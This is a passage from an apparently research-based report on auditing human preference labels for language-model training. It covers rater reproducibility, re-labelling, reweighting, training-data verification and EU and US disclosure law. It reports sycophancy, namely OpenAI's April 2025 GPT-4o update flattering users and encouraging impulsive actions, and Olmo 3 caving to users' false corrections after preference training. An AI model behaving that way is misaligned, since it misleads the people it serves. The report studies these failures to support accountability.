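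The ReproHum organisers, drawing on experience with repeated evaluations, call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. Two reports miscalculate CV*. Plátek and colleagues give 19.56 for real omissions, but that is the standard deviation, and the CV* formula gives about 87. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, report about 6.5 to 8.5 for a study in which people ranked texts from 1 to 3, but they did not shift the ranks to start at zero. Doing so gives about 15 to 20, which changes the result from good to medium.

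CV* also depends on where on the scale the scores fall. On the five-point scale, a drop from 4.8 to 4.4 gives a CV* of about 11, while an equal drop from 1.6 to 1.2 gives about 100. For preference data, CV* also depends on which answer's share is used. If answer A wins 60% of votes the first time and 55% the second, CV* is 8.7 when calculated from A's share and 11.7 when calculated from B's, which rose from 40% to 45%. An auditor of preference pairs is better off reporting the change in percentage points.

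A single CV* also doesn't show why the results differ. Belz applied the formula to seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams and gave a CV* of 2.6. Repeated weighings on the same scales gave a CV* of 0.1 or zero, and the heaviest readings were probably taken before conservators cleaned the ring. An auditor can do the same by having one team label some items twice before attributing a difference to a change of team.

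### The same number, ranking or conclusion

A repetition can succeed in one sense and fail in another. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites Cohen and colleagues' distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In a comparison of several systems, the finding is often their ranking.

In one repeated experiment, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. The original scores out of 5 were 4.71 for a new system, 4.08 for an older one and 4.95 for human writers. In the repetition, they were 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38. All three scores fell, with an average CV* of about 26, but the ranking was identical, so the new system still beat the old one. The repetition does not support concluding from the 4.71 that the new system's writing was nearly flawless.

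Repeating the labelling can leave a ranking unchanged but weaken the conclusion drawn from it. In both versions of the translation study, the program spotted omissions better than additions, but the gap fell from 34 percentage points to 12.

Agreement on individual labels matters most for training data, and it can be low even when the overall result is reproduced. Suppose the original raters preferred system A's answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and new raters also prefer it in 60, so CV* is zero. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would match on about 52 pairs (36 where both chose A and 16 where both chose B). The leaderboard would not change, but a reward model would receive a different label for nearly half of the pairs. In the translation study, the combined labels from the two pairs of raters matched on 96% of phrases flagged as additions but only 73% of those flagged as omissions.

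### What the ReproNLP rounds found

Laboratories reported their repetitions through ReproNLP, an annual exercise with a shared scoring method. The study that Loakman and Lin repeated is a good reason not to rely on a single attempt. In the original, three raters ranked explanations of why a claim was true or false by how well each covered the important points. They ranked human-written explanations first, then those from a model trained to explain and check claims together, then those from a model trained on the two tasks separately.

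Loakman and Lin gave 40 of the claims to three doctoral students and got the same order. A second laboratory also used three raters, who ranked the human explanations last. Belz and Thomson (2024) report both results in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They add that both laboratories recalculated the original averages from the raw responses, and that the two sets of averages matched neither the published figures nor each other.

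Two laboratories' results differed even more when they repeated another experiment from that round. In the original, people rated how informative various meeting summaries were, and human-written summaries scored 4.70 out of 5. One laboratory got 4.60 for the human-written summaries and the other got 2.40. The first laboratory's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores, and the second's had a correlation of 0.01. Anyone who had commissioned only one of these repetitions would have been confident in its result.

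*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers eight new repetitions of six experiments. The 2025 round was the fifth and probably the last. In the table, a ranking of two systems is upheld if the repetition put the same system ahead as the original experiment did.

| Raters' task | Raters in each repetition | Rankings upheld | Average CV* |
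|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Pick the text closest in meaning to the original | 120 | 6 of 6 in both repetitions | 4.1 |
| Rate readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| Rate preserved meaning from 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
| Pick the better of two summaries | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 33.9 |
| Find factual errors in definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

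In the last experiment, two new raters used the internet to check definitions of scientific terms for errors. The original study found clear differences between three systems, whose definitions both raters marked as wrong 16%, 33% and 67% of the time. For the new raters, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. With only two people, one unusually strict or hurried rater can erase the differences between systems.

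Over the three rounds from 2023 to 2025, laboratories repeated 26 evaluations. Eight had a CV* below 10, 13 fell between 10 and 30, and five were above 30. All 26 had authors willing and able to supply their materials, so evaluations in the field as a whole are probably less reproducible than these.

Across the 26, evaluations that asked people to compare outputs had an average CV* of 16.4, against 23.1 for those that asked for a separate rating of each output, which is fairly encouraging for preference pairs. Evaluations with more raters or fewer answer options also tended to have closer results, and those that asked people to count things did worst. But nobody assigned these features at random, and the comparisons often had dozens of raters or more, which could account for part of their advantage.

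When human results conflicted, Belz and colleagues also had language models do the task. On the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' output, ranking the systems in the same order as the original study. The organisers take this as a sign that the original results are closer to the truth and that the new raters may have been a statistical outlier. This reasoning is sound for questions of fact but less convincing for questions of taste or safety, because language models learn from human judgments and may share the original raters' biases.

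### The lesson of ImageNet

The best-known re-collection is of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. They kept nearly the same ranking, which counts against the suspicion that developers had tuned their models to the old test over the years.

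In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the selection of images. Recht's team had asked crowd workers whether each picture showed the object named in its label, then chosen new pictures with approval rates similar to those of the old ones. Each rate came from a small number of workers, so it was partly due to chance.

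An invented example shows how this makes the new test harder. Suppose 90% of workers approve a clear picture and 50% approve an unclear one. In the old set 80% of pictures are clear, but only 40% of the new candidates are. Among pictures that exactly seven of ten workers approved, about 66% of the old ones are clear, compared with about 25% of the new ones. The new pictures are therefore harder to recognise, even though the approval rates match. After allowing for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues found that only about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

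Anyone who rebuilds a preference dataset faces the same problem. If the new answers come from stronger models, more pairs will be close calls. Matching the new pairs to the old ones on observed rater agreement won't fully correct for this, because some close calls will be selected when a few raters agree by chance. A reward model would then score worse on the new pairs even if people's preferences had not changed.

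Filtering causes a similar problem when new raters judge the old pairs. Suppose half of all pairs are clear, with 90% of raters preferring the same answer, and half are toss-ups. The developer has three raters judge each pair and keeps only the unanimous ones. About a quarter of the remaining pairs will be toss-ups on which the raters agreed by chance. The published labels show perfect agreement, but a new rater will match them only about 80% of the time. NVIDIA's filter is more complicated, but it also favours pairs on which raters happened to agree, so an auditor who re-labels NVIDIA's dataset should expect agreement to fall.

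### Re-labelling a preference dataset

A disagreement rate can be estimated from a modest sample. If the auditor expects new raters to disagree with 25% of the old labels and wants to be within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of pairs is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.03²

or about 800. At four minutes a pair and $15 an hour, one new judgment on each pair would cost about $800. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 7,200 pairs. As with anchor items, it is better to use 40 raters with 20 pairs each than four raters with 200 each.

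A random sample of 800 pairs from HH-RLHF would include only about 216 from the conversations meant to provoke harm, and the margin of error for those pairs would be nearly 6 points. An auditor who cares about both the helpfulness and harmlessness data should draw 800 pairs from each and give labellers the original instructions for each set.

Following ReproHum's example, the auditor would hire two separate teams. Suppose each team disagrees with the original labels on 200 of the 800 pairs (25%). If the two teams also disagree with each other on about 200, there is no sign that the original raters were unusual. If they disagree with each other on only 80, the original labels either contain more slips or reflect a different standard. As with drift, changes that mostly go in one direction, such as towards more cautious answers, point to a different standard.

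A disagreement rate of 25% would not be alarming, since OpenAI's screened raters disagreed about as often when they compared answers for InstructGPT. The programmers who checked BigCodeArena's votes found 14% to 20% disagreement, but they were experts and the original voters were volunteers, so the disagreement may partly reflect the change of raters.

Some of the original conditions can't be recreated. Outsiders can re-label HH-RLHF's stored text, but they can't get new answers from the unreleased models that produced it or match a returning rater to their old labels. An interface can disappear within a year or two, as the translation study found, but a screenshot is often enough to build a reasonable copy.

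The original raters' situation is harder to recreate. People who worked on HH-RLHF and PRISM judged replies to their own messages, but a new rater reads a stranger's conversation and has to guess what that person wanted. For example, only the person who asked for a quick dinner recipe knows whether the reply suits their kitchen. People have also grown used to much better chatbots since 2022, so an answer that once seemed impressive may now seem clumsy. Either of these differences could make new labels disagree with the old ones, even if the original raters were careful.

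### Labels that anyone can recompute

Storing the steps behind each label can avoid some of these difficulties. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) do this in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, though with a language model instead of human raters.

The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, fills in a form about the prompt and each answer instead of choosing between the two answers directly. The form covers details such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules use the form to give each answer one of five verdicts, from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance", and the answer with the better verdict is labelled as preferred. Because the forms and rules are saved, anyone can recalculate the label without running the model again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels in their training set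 exactly.

Labels can be exactly repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose a student asks which chemical weapons armies used in the First World War. The topic is sensitive, but the question is historical and doesn't ask for instructions, so under the rules an informative answer is better than a refusal. If the model wrongly records that the student wants step-by-step instructions, then under the same rules the refusal counts as justified and the answer as harmful. This reverses the preference, and every recalculation will repeat the error.

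Mistakes of this kind appear to be common. Six people filled in the prompt part of the form for 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's entries with the most common human answer. On whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, the model matched people 76% of the time. In all 43 of its errors, it recorded a request for steps that people had not seen. For eight of the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm, the model replied with a refusal or a message of support instead of completing the form.

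The comparison covered only prompts, so it doesn't measure how many of the 465 final labels are wrong. Other checks show how much those labels depend on the first step. When the model read each prompt together with an answer instead of alone, 65 of the 465 labels reversed. When GLM-4.5-Air filled in the prompt part of the form, 46 labels reversed and 10 disappeared because no rule applied. With Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. When Llama judged the answers directly, its preference contradicted the label on 93 of the 443 pairs where it had one.

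Human raters could fill in a similar form. They would still make mistakes, and longer tasks cost more, but an auditor could then see which question two raters had answered differently. The translation study is a small example. Plátek and colleagues could trace much of the gap to trivial omissions because the raters had recorded their reasons.

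## Confirming that the feedback was used to train the model

A dataset can pass every check so far and still explain little about how a model behaves. Before training the model, the developer may filter the labels, give some more weight than others, mix them with AI feedback and fit a reward model to the mixture.

### How reweighting changes a preference

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is frank and the other agrees with whatever the user said. In 800 pairs the user asked a factual question, and in the other 200 the user was just chatting. Raters mostly prefer the frank answer when the question is factual and the one that agrees when the user is chatting. Both preferences are reasonable, and new raters would make the same choices.

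The developer wants the model to be better company, so it counts each chat pair four times.

| Pairs | Frank answer preferred | Agreeable answer preferred | Share for frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 560 | 240 | 70% |
| Chats | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| All pairs, counted equally | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| All pairs, chats counted four times | 720 | 880 | 45% |

The developer has turned a 60% preference for frank answers into a 55% preference for agreeable ones without changing any labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, the frank answer's reward goes from about 0.41 above the agreeable answer's to about 0.20 below it. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of conversation could still favour frankness about facts, but one that learns a single rule about agreement would apply the chat preference to questions about medicine.

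The labels alone can't reveal this. The auditor needs to know the weights, and ideally to fit a second reward model without them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

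OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

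OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update.

The trouble came from how much the clicks counted in training. An audit of the clicks themselves would probably have found nothing wrong, because a thumbs up accurately records that a user liked an answer.

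Outsiders could have checked very little before OpenAI released the update. They could see the thumbs buttons and read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. But OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little detail about the changes. An outside evaluator with early access could have detected the sycophancy by comparing the old and new versions on questions where the user states a wrong opinion, but this comparison would not have revealed the cause.

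The May post still doesn't give the weight of the new reward or the number of clicks behind it. It also reports no comparison between copies of the model trained with and without the new reward. That comparison would have tested OpenAI's explanation directly. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to describe known limitations when it announces updates, but not to publish its reward signals or their weights.

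### Records made before and during training

To trace feedback from a file of labels to a finished model, an auditor needs records that the developer creates along the way. The easiest to create is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing even one label produces a completely different string. If a developer publishes the hash in January and hands over the file in June, the auditor can confirm that nobody edited the labels in between. However, the hash doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that file.

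*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol called proof-of-training-data, which links a model to the data it was trained on. Training software uses a random seed, a number that determines the order in which the model receives the data. The protocol requires the developer to calculate this seed from the data's fingerprints. If the developer later claims to have used a different dataset, that dataset will produce a different order, which won't match the saved record of training.

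That record consists of the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. An auditor first looks for odd jumps between checkpoints, which can mean the developer has joined two separate training runs. The auditor then tests for memorisation. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has not trained on. The auditor samples 1% of the data and checks that this improvement appears at the right checkpoint.

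Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests would increase the computation needed for training by 1.3%. They tried the tests on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training.

The memorisation test can show whether a developer has exaggerated its use of human feedback. If a developer claims to have trained on 100,000 judgments but skipped half of them, the model should show no sign of having memorised the skipped half. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test could distinguish training on all the data in a segment from training that skipped 5% of it.

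Hidden additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for text that the developer has not handed over. Instead, the auditor can rerun a segment of training from one checkpoint, using only the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow a small margin. In a segment of GPT-2 training, this method exposed the addition of 50% more text from the same source, or just 5% more from a different one.

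If a developer had hidden extra data in three of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments, an auditor who reran two at random would have about a 31% chance of choosing at least one of the three. Rerunning two segments would take about 11% of the original computing. The auditor can improve on random selection by looking for unusually large changes between checkpoints, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could still escape detection.

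The developer also has to reveal its data, code and model to the auditor. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, suggests outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads its files and the cluster runs the checks, so the auditor never handles the files directly.

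A cryptographic proof could in principle establish that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. In 2023, Choi and colleagues judged this too slow to be practical for a whole training run. Shavit suggests using one for a smaller task, proving that two sets of model weights are close without disclosing either.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
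| Fingerprint of the data | Nobody has changed the file since a given date | Doesn't depend on the model | Almost nothing |
| Training logs and memorisation tests | Training used most of the declared data | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training |
| Rerunning a segment | The declared data produced that part of the model | 124 million parameters | The share of training repeated, plus similar chips |
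| Cryptographic proof of a whole run | The computation followed the declared steps | None in Choi and colleagues' work | Too slow in 2023 |
| Sealed cluster | The same as the checks it runs, without exposing secrets | A proposal only | A facility that both sides trust |

These experiments all cover the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fitting a reward model also uses a fixed dataset, so the same protocol should work there, though Choi and colleagues did not try it. They state that the protocol does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates new answers during training and nobody can fingerprint those in advance.

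That leaves a gap at the stage where the developer uses a reward model to train the main model. An auditor could narrow it by asking for a fingerprint of the reward model and a log of the answers it scored. Rescoring 1,000 logged answers would show whether the declared reward model produced the recorded scores, but not whether the developer used those scores as claimed or whether any other reward was involved.

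### Testing whether a pair was in the training data

If a developer kept no such records or won't share them, an outsider can look for traces of the data in the finished model. Researchers call this membership inference. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test specifically for preference pairs. It measures how much training changed the model's probability of writing each answer:

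score = P_after(chosen) / P_before(chosen) − P_after(rejected) / P_before(rejected)

If the chosen answer became 1.5 times as likely and the rejected answer 0.8 times as likely, the score is 0.7. A high score suggests that the pair was in the training data.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the probability that a random pair from the training data scores higher than a random pair from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Feng and colleagues experimented with a model called Mistral-7B and questions from Stack Exchange. The AUC was 0.93 when they trained the model directly on the pairs (direct preference optimisation), but only 0.52 when they trained it using a reward model fitted to the pairs.

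Even the higher figure drops in larger training runs. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained a version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 260,000 preference pairs. They randomly held back some pairs, so they knew which ones the model had never processed. Feng and colleagues' test achieved an average AUC of at most 0.525.

With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unused pairs, the test correctly flagged at most 6.3% of used ones. That small difference may be luck, because another version of the test flagged only 5.1% of used pairs.

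The amount of training data seems to explain much of the decline. In a separate experiment on example answers instead of preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that the AUC of one test fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the training set grew from 10,000 examples to a million. They also trained on each preference pair only once, at a learning rate 80 times lower than for example answers. Each pair therefore changed the model very little, which could also weaken the memorisation test in Choi and colleagues' protocol.

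*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The average AUC on preference data was 0.50, although the sample had only 113 training pairs. The more effective tests averaged 0.90 on one set of school mathematics problems, so the methods can work on some kinds of data.

A poorly chosen comparison group can also make a useless test look excellent. When Zhang and colleagues compared mathematics problems with general questions, one test separated them with an AUC of 0.95 because their subjects differed, although the model had trained on neither group. An auditor who compared HH-RLHF's pairs from 2022 with newly written ones could similarly mistake the differences between them for evidence that a model had trained on HH-RLHF. The unused pairs need to come from the same project, so the developer or vendor must usually have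 set some aside.

These tests also require the model's exact probabilities, and Feng and colleagues' version needs an earlier copy of the model or a closely related model. Companies with closed models rarely provide both. On current evidence, neither a negative result nor a single flagged pair shows whether a developer used a dataset.

### What open releases allow outsiders to rerun

Outsiders don't need to search for traces if the developer publishes everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3's development. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which they value at $2.75 million. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the preference stage of a smaller version, which costs far less,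 on eight chips.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used the release to look for the source of sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They asked the model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

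This would have been hard to predict by reading the data. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded the model for giving in. The team also used software to find and remove up to 60,000 suspect pairs, but this had little effect on the behaviour.

Retraining gave a better clue. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained on only those pairs, the rate at which the model gave in to users rose to 35%, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred. Qwen3-32B itself gave in to users far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model seems to have learned that difference from answers on unrelated subjects.

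The swap is strong evidence that these pairs caused the change, and weaker evidence about which feature of the answers was responsible, since large and small models differ in many ways. But the team also trained models on answers from 15 pairings of large and small models, and the gap in sycophancy within each pairing predicted much of the result.

The team found a similar effect in Tülu 3, an earlier open model from Ai2. Its original preference training slightly reduced sycophancy. When the team kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate rose to more than twice what it was before preference training.

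Replacing the models that write the answers can also affect the trained model's ability. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that training a small Qwen model on OLMo 2's original preference mixture raised its average score across seven tests by 3.2 points, while training it on datasets built from a single pair of models raised the score by about 0.6 points on average.

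None of the preferences in the Olmo 3 dataset came from raters:

| Part of Olmo 3's preference data | Pairs | How the preferred answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Large model against small model | 125,000 | The large model's answer always wins |
| Answers from a pool of 23 models | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 judges them |
| Longer conversations | 10,000 | Built from conversations that models generated |

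The preferences in Tülu 3's dataset also came from a GPT model. People still contributed indirectly, for example by writing some of the prompts.

Newer open releases have made such experiments easier. In March 2026, Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, another fully open model with 7 billion parameters, and in October it published a redesigned version of its training code. Zhang and colleagues also used Apertus 1.5, a 2026 family of models with public training data and up to 70 billion parameters.

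Outsiders can therefore trace AI feedback into a finished model, but no open model yet lets them do the same with human feedback. They could come close by using NVIDIA's public pairs of answers to train two copies of Olmo 3, one on the human raters' choices and the other on GPT-4.1's choices between the same answers. Any difference between the copies that was consistent over several runs would come from whether people or GPT-4.1 made the choices.

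### What people still decide

Lambert notes that many newer teams avoid human raters by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models, and he expects AI feedback to take over more of the work. Much of the remaining demand for human data is for writing prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Developers also use written principles. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says its rewards take into account, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. Only the last clearly depends on human feedback. OpenAI does not specify whether the others come from raters, a model or a program.

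For some tasks, a simple program can do the grading. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish, once with the rule that every sentence must start with "g" and once without it. The developer can then mark the first version as preferred without anyone having to read either poem. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that this kind of training needs no preference data.

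Training a model with rewards leaves fainter traces than training it on worked examples. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in both ways. After training on worked solutions, the model predicted those solutions better than ones it had not trained on, by 0.16 on the study's scale. When a program rewarded only correct final answers, the gap was below 0.01.

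People still make important choices in these systems, but fewer people make them, and each choice affects more labels. Someone wrote the instructions that GPT-4.1 followed to label 125,000 pairs. If those instructions gave too much weight to a confident tone, the error could affect the whole set, whereas one careless rater would spoil only a few hundred labels.

An auditor can check an AI judge much as they would check human raters. They need the judge's exact version and instructions, and can have people judge a random sample under the same instructions. About 800 pairs are enough, as when re-labelling a human dataset. The auditor should also run the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. They should do this soon, because a company may withdraw the model.

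If a program grades the answers, the auditor can read its code and look for bad answers that would pass. For example, a program that only checks whether every sentence of a poem starts with "g" would pass a poem that makes no sense. The labels in Olmo 3's other large group of pairs rest on the assumption that a larger model writes the better answer, so there is no judge to check. Raters could test that assumption on a sample, but Blank and colleagues' experiments suggest that they might agree with nearly every label and still miss the sycophancy.

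AI feedback may also reflect older human judgments. If OpenAI's raters helped to train GPT-4.1, their preferences may have influenced its choices for Olmo 3.

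## Obtaining access as an auditor or regulator

Most of the checks described so far need something that only the developer or a vendor has. An auditor can ask for it, negotiate a contract that includes it, or work for a regulator that can demand it. A narrow request is harder to refuse than a broad one, so it helps to know the minimum each check requires.

### The least access each check needs

| Question | Evidence | Least access that suffices |
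|---|---|---|
| Which records exist? | An inventory with dates and the holder of each record | Public documents, if the developer has published an inventory |
| What standard did the instructions set? | Every version, with dates | Confidential documents |
| How did the vendor choose and pay raters? | Tests, pass marks and payment rules | Confidential documents, usually the vendor's |
| What happened on the job? | Raters' accounts, messages and screenshots | Interviews with raters |
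| Did haste or answer position affect the labels? | Times, positions and the number of labels per rater | Rater-level logs |
| How often did raters agree? | Each rater's verdict before filtering | A sample of labelled items |
| Did standards drift? | Dated labels under stable identifiers, with repeats or anchor items | Rater-level logs |
| What did raters favour? | Both answers and the label, for thousands of pairs | A sample of labelled items |
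| Would new raters choose the same? | About 800 random pairs and the instructions | A sample of labelled items, plus confidential documents |
| Did the feedback shape the model? | Filters, weights and a record of the training run | Training records |

Public documents rarely give an auditor information beyond the first row. The G7 countries' voluntary reporting framework includes a question about whether companies provide information about their data sources, including the sourcing of data annotation. In response, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to a section of the company's website.

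For the rows that need a sample, the auditor should draw it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs and 5% of the labels are faulty. A random sample of 800 pairs would include about 40 faulty ones, but a developer that picks the 800 itself can leave out all the faulty ones. The developer should first give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each pair, so that later edits can be detected. The auditor should then select pairs by random row number.

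The list could still be incomplete, so it is useful to check it against the vendor's invoices. If the vendor billed for 120,000 pairs and the file has 100,000, the developer needs to explain what happened to the other 20,000. A filter may have removed them, or the developer may have used them to train a different model.

### What EU law reaches

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules that mention labelling are in the first set.

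According to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for preparing their data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For preference data, that could oblige a developer to say whether its raters were copying the designers' judgment or reporting what a community thinks. Coyne found that many instructions don't make this distinction.

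Annex IV lists the technical documentation for the same systems. The list the EU adopted in 2024, shown on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, includes datasheets on the training data and a description of "labelling procedures". Article 74 of the Act also gives national authorities access to the datasets themselves where they need it for their work. Together these provisions would cover much of the table above, although none of them mentions preferences or human feedback.

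None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that delayed them, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The duties were delayed partly because companies were still waiting for the technical standards that translate the law into procedures.

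Even after those dates, the rules will not cover most of the feedback used to train commercial chatbots. Suppose a company builds a CV-screening tool on top of someone else's chatbot and collects 5,000 preference pairs to adjust it. The company would have to document how it labelled those pairs. It would probably know nothing about the far larger set used to train the chatbot, and Annex IV requires it only to describe how it used or modified the chatbot.

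General-purpose models have their own documentation rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027. Annex XI, reproduced in *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires information on the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for biases. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning. Human feedback fits under several of these headings, but Annex XI doesn't mention it or labelling by name.

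A voluntary code helps developers meet these duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form with a box for describing the main stages of training, with a recommended length of 400 words. The box's sample text describes a model trained on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes over the data. A developer that follows the sample will confirm that it used preference data, but could leave out who the raters were and what instructions they had.

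Only national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can obtain the contents of this box. The AI Office must make the request, may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work, and must keep the contents confidential. Signatories of the code promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release and to protect them from unintended changes, so the form could still be available after the staff who filled it in have left. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

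The public gets a summary of the training data instead. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), even developers of open models have to publish one, and it must cover every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning". The summary therefore has to cover human feedback, but not in much detail. A developer has to name a private dataset from a third party only if its existence is already public, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. The developer can also give minimal information about data from users and doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

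The Commission kept the summary short to avoid revealing exactly how companies select data and train their models, which is what an auditor wants to know. So far, this kind of filing has produced OpenAI's two sentences and Google's single phrase about preference data, both quoted near the start. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

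The AI Office can also investigate developers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request a developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the developer risks a fine for a misleading or incomplete answer. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model, appoint outside experts and request technical access, including source code.

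These powers date from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* and *Article 92*. The July amendments did not change either article, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

Neither article mentions labels or raters, so what the AI Office can obtain under them depends on why it asks. Suppose a developer documents that it removed biased labels before training. The AI Office could ask for the rule it used, the number of labels it removed and arguably a sample of pairs to check whether the description is true. It would have more trouble justifying a request for the same sample only to find out whether new raters would agree, because the Act doesn't require a general-purpose model's labels to be repeatable. For the most powerful models, it could argue that unreliable safety labels are a systemic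 risk. A developer could contest that argument, and the AI Office has had these powers for only four months.

### California and Congress

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It counts fine-tuning as training, so preference data falls within its scope. The summary must cover the datasets' sources and approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned or modified them, when the data was collected, and the types of any labels.

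A sentence such as "between 100,000 and 1 million pairs of chatbot answers, each marked with the one a contractor preferred" would probably satisfy the rule about labels, and it would give an auditor more information than most system cards do. But the law doesn't mention human feedback, sets no penalty of its own and gives nobody the right to see the data behind the summary.

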